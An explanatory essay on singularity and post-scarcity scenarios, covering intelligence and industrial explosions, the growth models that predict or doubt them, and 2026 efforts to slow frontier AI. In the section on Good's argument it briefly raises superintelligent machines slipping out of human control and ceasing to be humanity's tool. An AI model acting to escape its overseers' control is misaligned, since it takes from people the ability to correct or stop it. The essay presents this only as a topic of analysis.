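# How feasible are a technological singularity and a post-scarcity economy built by self-replicating machines?

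## What a singularity, a self-replicating machine and post-scarcity are

A technological singularity is a hoped-for or feared point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. In the most extreme version, artificial intelligence (AI) designs better AI, robots build factories that make more robots and factories, and output grows until nobody goes short of material goods or there is enough industry to remake a planet. People who disagree about whether this could happen are often arguing about different things, because the word "singularity" has at least three meanings and the scenario has at least six parts.

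### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, such as where it divides by zero. In physics, it is the infinitely dense centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to technology in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how ever faster progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

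The popular use of "singularity" dates from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge prepared for a NASA symposium. Vinge expected technology to produce minds greater than the human one, whether through computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology. He expected this to lead to "a point where our models must be discarded". Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running a "what if" in their heads. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be to humans roughly what humans are to animals, which do not forecast human affairs. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

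The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a wider public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, described a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring some twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. To show why people might not see this coming, the chapter describes a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of the lake. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil identified the singularity with an event, the merging of human brains with AI around 2045. He also explained the word as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend so large a shift, which is closer to Vinge's view.

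A third meaning is the intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished a modest and a strong form of each of these three ideas. The modest forms are compatible: technological change feeds on itself, smarter minds would make the future stranger than most science fiction, and intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong forms contradict each other. If technology follows smooth curves that allow fairly precise dates, then the future beyond smarter-than-human AI cannot also be absolutely unpredictable. Nor can today's curve for computer chips continue unchanged to 2099 if machine researchers start speeding up the work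 halfway there. The claim of absolute unpredictability also seems too strong in itself, since a spectator who cannot guess a chess program's next move can still predict that it will win.

An intelligence explosion also differs from faster economic growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the difference with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers supply skilled labour by running scanned copies of human brains. The world economy in Hanson's model doubles within months, although nobody in it is smarter than the smartest person alive today.

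### Three shapes of growth

All these arguments lean on the shapes of growth curves. One equation yields the shapes that matter most, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes it as the standard starting point for models of AI that improves AI:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is whatever is growing, such as factory output or some measure of an AI system's ability, and dA/dt is its growth rate. The constant k scales that rate, and the exponent r determines how strongly it depends on A. When r = 0, the rate is constant and growth is linear. When r = 1, the rate is proportional to A and growth is exponential. When r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and growth is hyperbolic.

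In the table, A starts at 1 in every column and k is 0.1 per year. Only r differs.

| Year | Linear (r = 0) | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 50 | 6.00 | 148 | none |

After one year the columns are almost the same, so slightly noisy data would make it hard to tell which curve they came from. The curves differ in doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. In the linear column the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 20 and the one after that 40. In the exponential column every doubling takes 6.9 years. In the hyperbolic column the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 10 years. The quantity in the model therefore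 becomes infinite at year 10, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a definite date, because its doublings don't get any shorter. It also has no special moment of take-off. The position of the "knee", where Kurzweil wrote that the curve turns explosive, depends on the scale chosen for the axis.

Few people, if any, expect growth to become literally infinite. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field does, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates "will still be finite". The usual comparison is with a population that grows exponentially until food or space runs short, when its growth curve flattens into an S. A hyperbola could likewise fit AI progress or industrial output well over a large range and then stop fitting. By the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity, something the model leaves out must have become the main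 influence on growth.

Growth can also outpace every exponential without a finite-time singularity. If A grows at a speed equal to A multiplied by its own logarithm, which is slightly more than proportional to A, the result is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Its value is still finite on every date. Ord's more important point is that real feedback loops move in steps. An AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can do any research, and a factory has to exist before it can build the next one. The length of one cycle is the generation time. Suppose the generation time is a year and A grows each year by its own square. Then A runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but A is still finite at the end of every year. A finite-time singularity requires the generation time itself to shrink towards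 zero, and quickly enough. So if some measure of AI ability grew 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, that would be alarming, but it would not show that growth was hyperbolic.

Whether progress is exponential also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same programs' odds of winning have improved exponentially.

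At a steady growth rate, an economy's doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage rate. An economy that grows 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. One that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years and about a million times larger after twenty, if nothing stopped it.

### Machines that copy themselves, and what they might be for

A self-replicating system is a set of machines that together can make a working copy of the whole set from raw materials and energy. Such a system is usually a whole industry rather than a single robot that builds its own copy. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) points out that a humanoid robot uses much the same parts as a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive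 cost.) To copy itself, the robot would need mines, smelters, a battery plant, a chip factory and power stations, plus the machines that make the equipment for all of these. Binder's calculation divides the United States economy into 402 industries that buy from one another.

Seen this way, the present economy is already a self-replicating system except for its workers. Factories produce the steel, tools and trucks that go into more factories, but they cannot produce the people who work in them. Under full automation, machines could do every task that production needs, including making more machines, so replication would no longer depend on human workers. An industrial explosion is rapidly accelerating production by automated industry that builds more automated industry. It is the physical counterpart of the intelligence explosion. Binder estimates that physical output would double roughly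 every year in an industrial explosion, compared with every few decades now.

Living things show that much more compact replicators are possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs and can double their total mass in less than a week under ideal conditions. This is evidence that physics allows such replicators, but it doesn't show that engineers can build anything comparable. Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine, which existed only on paper, did not settle that question either. A system's closure is how much of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions it can supply, and this determines whether it replicates or only assembles what others ship to it. Binder acknowledges that the factories and machines an automated economy would need do not exist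 yet.

Post-scarcity is a state in which people can have most of the goods they want for almost no human work or cost. How much output that requires depends on what people want. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings, not counting the new things people would want once production was cheap. MacAskill sets a higher standard, a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. Both standards leave out positional goods, such as status or the best house on the bay. Factories cannot make more of these because their value depends on others having less of them.

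Terraforming means changing a planet's air, temperature or surface so that life from Earth can live there. It would take far more material than rockets could carry, and self-replication seems to offer a way around that limit. One tonne of equipment that doubled every year on site would grow to about a billion tonnes after thirty years. This assumes thirty doublings in a row without a shortage of parts, ore or power, and with no outside help nearby for repairs.

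### Six claims that can come apart

Told as a single story, the scenario sounds like something to accept or reject whole. It contains several claims, and they need different evidence.

1. AI can do all the cognitive work that people do.
2. AI research feeds on itself, so that each better system speeds up the making of the next.
3. Robots can do all the physical work.
4. Automated industry can copy itself quickly.
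5. The limits that energy, heat and materials set are far off.
6. The abundance reaches people.

Binder accepts that AI could do all cognitive work, infers that it could then run robots, and calculates that industry could copy itself in about a year. The calculation assumes no self-improving AI and no new technology. If it is right, an industrial explosion does not require an intelligence explosion, so diminishing returns in AI research, even if they come soon, would not by themselves rule out self-replicating factories.

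Conversely, AI might improve itself quickly inside data centres while mines and building sites continue at their old pace. MacAskill expects the greatest acceleration in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. The paper gives roughly even odds that AI could keep improving itself through better software alone.

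*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the claim about AI research into three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. If the software loop were too weak to sustain itself, the three together might still be strong enough. But expanding chip production means building plants, which takes far longer than training a model, and an intelligence explosion that relies on this loop depends on the industrial explosion.

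Industry that copies itself could also stop growing after a handful of doublings because it lacks energy or somewhere to put the waste heat. Even unlimited production wouldn't determine who gets the goods. Binder is confident about the factories but worries about distribution, because governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and a state whose machines did both jobs could ignore its people, as some oil-rich rulers already do. Abundance might even come without a singularity. Vinge described a future in which computers become very powerful but nobody manages to automate the design work, so runaway progress never starts. People would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

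Each of the six claims can be likely while the complete story is unlikely. For illustration, someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the complete story about 26 percent. The industrial version does not need self-improving AI, and the remaining five claims together have about a 33 percent chance at the same odds.

People who have thought about the scenario tend towards one of three views. Some hold that full automation would make growth explode, because the supply of workers would no longer limit production once machines could build machines. Others expect bottlenecks to keep growth slow, because some essential task will limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. And some think the whole chain of claims is too speculative to guide what anyone does now.

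## The view that full automation would make growth explode

The case for explosive growth combines two lines of thought that developed separately. I. J. Good asked what would happen once machines could design machines, and economists asked why investment alone has never made growth explode.

### Good's argument

Good set out his half in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs in five steps.

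1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

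Good's last step requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted the passage in 1993 and thought Good had left out the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

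The first three steps are hard to dispute, because the definition of "ultraintelligent" already includes skill at design. The fourth needs a further assumption. Suppose the first machine improves on its designer by 10 percent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. The improvements never stop, yet together they add up to less than 22 percent. Good showed that progress could continue without people, but not how fast or how far it would go. His argument also covers only thinking, and a machine that designs a factory still needs people or other machines to build it.

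### The one input that investment cannot produce

The economic argument requires only machines that can do people's jobs, even if they are no cleverer than people. In the simplest models, output depends on capital (machines, buildings, tools) and labour. A society can add capital by investing part of its output, but it cannot produce more workers that way.

Investment in machines runs into diminishing returns when the workforce stays the same. In a textbook economy where capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26 percent. Machines also wear out, so eventually all saving goes into replacing them and growth from investment stops. Rich countries have kept growing anyway because technology has made each worker roughly 2 percent more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell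 and Korinek, 2023).

Now let machines do everything that workers do. Trammell and Korinek write output as

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what one unit of each produces in a year. The workforce stays fixed while the machines multiply, so the second term soon hardly matters and the economy behaves as if Y = AK. Doubling the machines now doubles output. In this setting A has a concrete meaning: it is how many machines one machine can build in a year.

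If the owners reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the stock changes by

dK/dt = sAK − dK

and grows at the constant rate sA − d. The table works this out for some invented values, with 5 percent of machines wearing out each year.

| Machines built per machine per year (A) | Share of output reinvested (s) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
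| 0.3 | 25% | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 1.5 years |

The economy in the first row is fully automated but still grows at an ordinary pace. Replacing labour removes the ceiling on growth through investment, but rapid growth also requires machines that quickly earn back their cost (a high A) and owners who reinvest much of the return in more machines (a high s). Binder's estimate that physical output could double in about a year therefore depends on the values of A and s.

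Even the bottom row shows ordinary exponential growth. Growth accelerates only if A rises, and investors would have good reason to raise it. Once labour no longer limits output, money spent on better machines earns more than money spent on making workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next.

Trammell and Korinek examined whether people, once that rich, would save too little for growth to keep accelerating. The interest that savers earn rises with A, and on standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. Growth would stop accelerating only if people's appetite for further gains faded quickly enough as they grew richer.

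In these models, growth could also explode without a sudden breakthrough in AI. A robot that costs more than a worker today becomes worth buying once wages have risen far enough. So if machines that can do all work are possible at any price, rising wages should eventually lead somebody to build them. People who hold this view therefore tend to treat full automation as a matter of time. But the models assume that machines can replace workers at every necessary task, and they provide no evidence for that assumption.

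The stock of machines can grow rapidly before the whole economy is automated. This happens in an economy Trammell and Korinek consider, where machines can make all capital goods but people are still needed for some consumer services. How much of this growth reaches consumers depends on how well machines can replace people in those services. If they are poor substitutes, the number of factories could explode while the supply of services such as childcare stays fairly ordinary.

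Carl Shulman, a researcher who has argued at length for explosive growth, pointed out in a 2024 interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs a fifth of a cent per hour, while a skilled worker earns thousands of times as much. If computers ever came near the brain's efficiency, the return on building more of them, and robots for them to operate, would be enormous. Such efficiency is physically possible, since the brain achieves it, but nobody has shown that engineers can reach it. Given how high wages are relative to electricity costs, though, hardware much less efficient than the brain could still be profitable.

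MacAskill and Moorhouse emphasize research more than factories. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but the supply of AI researchers can grow as fast as chips and software allow. They think this could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. In their view, technology improves as machines multiply, so A and K in the equation above rise together.

### Which kinds of explosion the models allow

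Trammell and Korinek sort several kinds of "explosive" growth by what gets automated. In the table below, a "faster exponential" means a higher but steady growth rate. Double exponential growth outpaces any steady rate, and hyperbolic growth is faster still.

| What machines take over | Condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Natural resources do not limit output | Double exponential |
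| Production | Natural resources take a fixed share of income | Faster exponential |
| Research | Discoveries speed up later research weakly | Faster exponential |
| Research | Discoveries speed up later research strongly | Hyperbolic |
| Research | Experiments must wait for one another | Faster exponential |
| Research | Rapid invention destroys inventors' profits | Could go either way |
| Production and research | Most cases | Hyperbolic |

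When machines take over production, growth rises in every row. When they take over research alone, the result depends on how much extra researchers help, which Trammell and Korinek call λ, and how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, which they call β. Extra researchers help less than proportionally because they duplicate work and wait for one another's results. If machines do the research while factories still need workers, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λ − β), where A now stands for the level of technology. In the standard equation that Ord uses, r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ is larger than β. When λ is smaller, growth fades unless the population keeps growing.

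For the economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ is about a third of β. At that ratio, with a population that grows 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which is far from an explosion. Estimates of the ratio are much higher for chips and AI software, so people who expect an intelligence explosion focus on those fields rather than the average industry. Trammell and Korinek also allow for a large temporary burst of progress as more computers are used for research, and that might be enough to make growth explode if it produced the robots that automate production.

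Automating production matters more than automating research alone, in the sense that self-copying machines raise growth whatever the values of λ and β, while automated research by itself may not. When both are automated, extra output is used to build more machines, the machines do more research, and the research makes every machine more productive. Growth then turns hyperbolic even if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quite quickly.

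Growth could still be very fast with limited natural resources, at least for a while. Landowners and other resource owners receive less than 5 percent of income today. If that share stays at 5 percent, technology improves by 1 percent a year, and automation raises capital's share of income from 33 percent to 95 percent, steady growth rises from about 1.5 percent a year to 20 percent. But if output grew a thousandfold while the supply of some resource barely increased, its owners' share of income could rise above 5 percent and growth would slow.

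None of this has appeared in economic data so far. In the September 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek found that capital and labour still complemented each other, that growth was not rising, and that supply chains for robots and computers showed little sign of rapid growth. They add that this is weak evidence against an explosion that begins in research, because the theory predicts little advance warning in economic statistics. This is a fair point, but it also makes the theory hard to test early.

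### From workers with headsets to nanotechnology

The growth models assume full automation without describing how an economy would get there. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar try to describe the steps in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call the note rough, and several of its numbers are guesses, but it is one of the few attempts to say what would happen first.

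In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers, so this stage needs no new robots. People in factories and on building sites wear cameras and microphones, and an AI system uses the feeds to advise each of them in real time, redesign the process and coordinate the whole site. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, the product of three gains.

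- Average workers become as productive as the best, for a gain of about 2. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
- Average firms become as well run as top firms, which are about 3 times as productive as the mean.
- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into manual work, roughly doubling the manual workforce.

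The product is 12, which they round to 10. The first two gains probably overlap, since a top firm may owe part of its lead to top workers. It may also owe part to better machines, which a headset can't supply. The third gain assumes that millions of former accountants would take building jobs and that tools, materials and power would be available for them. So tenfold looks optimistic. But even a threefold gain would be extraordinary, and it would come from equipment that mostly exists.

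In the second stage, robots replace human workers. Many would be humanoid at first, because existing tools and buildings suit human bodies, and more specialised machines would follow. Once robots can do all the physical work, including making robots, they can multiply without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and that later doublings would be faster as production experience lowers costs.

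The third stage is nanotechnology, by which Davidson and Hadshar mean very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Bacteria reproduce faster than rats, for example, partly because a smaller body has more surface for its mass and can take in material more quickly. Davidson and Hadshar infer that engineers would keep shrinking the machinery until output doubled in weeks or days. The evidence for this stage is indirect. It comes from living things, basic engineering principles such as the ratio of surface to mass, and cost trends in existing industries, which Davidson and Hadshar extend across a billionfold increase in robot production. No engineer has built a microscopic machine that can both copy itself and make something like a refrigerator on instruction, and bacteria can do only the first.

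They expect all this to begin after the intelligence explosion, because AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than all manual work combined, produces a large record of documents and code to learn from, and happens on computers, without the mechanical failures of physical work. They also expect the physical feedback loop to run more slowly. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies almost at once, while a company with a perfect robot design would need years to manufacture a million robots. They also think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with about two years for AI chips and a year or less for AI algorithms, but this is a weaker reason because the range for robots includes the figure for chips.

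### Would anyone hold back?

Even if all of this is feasible, people might choose not to do it. Those who expect an explosion usually answer that competition would make restraint unstable, because anyone who held back would see rivals gain benefits such as cures, cheap goods and weapons.

If one country's industry doubled every year while a rival with ten times as much industry banned self-copying factories and grew 2 percent a year, the smaller country would overtake the larger one in about three and a half years. After ten years, its industry would be more than eighty times as large as the rival's. A government that expected this would find it hard to keep the ban, even if its citizens disliked robots.

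There is no automated industry to restrain yet, but the makers of AI provided a partial test of the argument in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

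In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a plan to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Companies in democracies would also agree on limits, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Later that month six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as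 an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Anthropic then slowed down alone. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). No incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

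A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in the race, but it would slow the technology very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay, and Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day rule would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day rule by about four months. Researchers would keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.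 These figures are rough because they depend on one model of AI progress, but they suggest that companies can exercise only a little restraint on their own.

In November Amodei (2026), who had just ordered the delay, called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his reasons was the argument from competition, that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

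Governments could restrain growth where companies cannot, since a law binds competitors too. Three serious bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal agency require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. An industry that doubles every year would nearly triple in that time.

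American law does not bind China. After a state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

The United States could act before there is a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's own plan puts international coordination first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would end the pause and have development resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

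The record of 2026 therefore fits fairly well with the claim that competitors will slow down alone by about as much as they can without losing their place, and that a longer slowdown needs an agreement that binds their rivals. It contradicts the stronger claim that nobody will ever slow down alone. Self-copying factories might be easier to cover in such an agreement than AI training, because they need land, power lines and a lot of ore, and are visible from satellites. But they would also give each side a stronger reason to cheat, since a country that started a year early would be twice its rival's size by the time the rival began.

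## The view that bottlenecks would keep growth slow

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and this long-run rate did not change as Americans adopted electric light, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The economist Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion in an instant.

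Deciding which matrix to invert is a weak link, a necessary task that limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, illustrates the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. In Trammell and Korinek's models of explosive growth, machines can replace workers at every necessary task, whereas the case for slow growth concerns the period when some of those tasks still need people.

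### How a scarce task limits output

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It treats the economy as a long list of tasks. Within any one task, machines and workers are interchangeable, and firms use whichever is cheaper. It is much harder to substitute one task for another. When building a house, for example, extra bricks can't make up for missing wiring.

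The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Total output Y depends on the amounts of the separate tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. In an economy with two tasks and two units of each, 1/Y = ½ + ½, so output is 1. If a machine then does the first task in infinite quantity, that task's term falls to zero, leaving 1/Y = ½, and output rises to 2. It can't go higher, because there are only two units of the second task. The same ceiling exists for any σ below 1.

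If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs and becomes free, while the supply of everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is simply 1/(1−s).

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
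| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would make Americans about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, even unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. They assume that cognitive work accounts for half of all pay, and so a third of the economy. Conversable Economist reports a similar result from Jones's journal essay, a gain of 19 percent when cognitive work makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2.

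There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Economists who estimate how easily capital replaces labour nearly always get values under 1, and one review of that literature puts the value at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks. Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below 1. If cheap computing could stand in for other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of income on it as its price collapsed. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

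The bottom row of the table is less certain. At a 95 percent share, the gain ranges from about twofold to 8,000-fold depending on σ, and nobody has measured σ in an economy nearly that automated.

### What automation did for past growth

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much past growth came from automation. Their first answer is none, because a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better and people hardly do. They estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people since 1950.

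They then imagine that no more tasks were automated after 1950, but that the machines already in use kept improving. The country would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra machines and extra work do not explain. The tasks that people still did would have limited the gains from better machines.

The weak point in this accounting is the data. No agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was, decade by decade. They call this a "heroic measurement". The tool's estimates imply that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023. If automation went only half as fast as these estimates suggest, the estimated lead of machines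 over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is also still changing. The summary of the pair's February presentation, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed around half of past growth to automation.

Taken at face value, the accounting supports both sides. It shows that weak links limited growth, but also that growth came from moving tasks to machines, so a technology that moved them much faster should raise growth. Past automation took over a little under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, the fifth of tasks that people still do would take about forty years to halve.

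### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti model a future in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. They assume that people get 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year, and run the model at two speeds.

In the first run, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. In the second run, every industry behaves like the computer industry, where machines have outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income reaches a finite-time singularity around 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

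These figures come from the March 2026 version. Jones's slides for a talk that May showed slightly higher growth in the slow run and labeled the fast run's peak as 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that peak to 2040.

Whether machines ever take over the last tasks makes little difference to growth at first. Jones and Tonetti model three cases, in which machines eventually do every task, never do 3 percent of them, or approach doing them all without ever doing so. In the slow run, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years and then diverge. Growth explodes if machines take over every task, but sinks towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, if 3 percent of tasks stay human for good. In the in-between case, growth heads towards 19 percent a year, though it takes far longer than a lifetime to get there.

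In Jones and Tonetti's model, full automation does arrive, but growth is slow because automation spreads gradually. They take both the slow and the fast speeds of automation from the past. Even the fast run describes an economy made up of very good computer industries, without a machine that learns many jobs at once.

### How long the last tasks hold out

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) mainly criticises the model for having a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks alike, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it would be most profitable. (Jones himself says in his slides that weak links earn high returns.) The model also has no AI that specifically improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey was responding to an earlier version of the model, admits that such changes are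 easier to propose than to build into a model, and offers no growth forecast of his own.

Binder objects to the bottleneck argument on different grounds. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. This matches the table's twentyfold figure only by coincidence, since the formula holds the supply of the remaining tasks fixed and gives 20 only when σ is 0.5. Binder lets that supply grow, and his twentyfold gain holds even if tasks cannot substitute for each other at all. His argument does require former accountants and drivers to do the remaining task about as well as the people who do it now. Many could probably learn to wire a factory, but few could learn to design the machines that make computer chips.

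Twentyfold growth would take a little over four years at Binder's estimated pace of a doubling a year, and about 150 years at 2 percent a year. Binder expects the last tasks to have been automated by the time growth reaches the ceiling. That leaves about four years to automate them in his scenario, compared with decades in Jones and Tonetti's.

Bayesian Investor thinks that this explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. He forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because he expects robots to be able to do general labour about as well as a typical person around the end of this decade. Once no human task holds production back, he argues, σ stops mattering for this purpose, and the remaining limits are things like energy. His evidence is mostly how quickly AI has caught up with people on cognitive tests, plus some research on dexterous robots. He asserts that the trend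 carries over to physical work, which the other side doubts.

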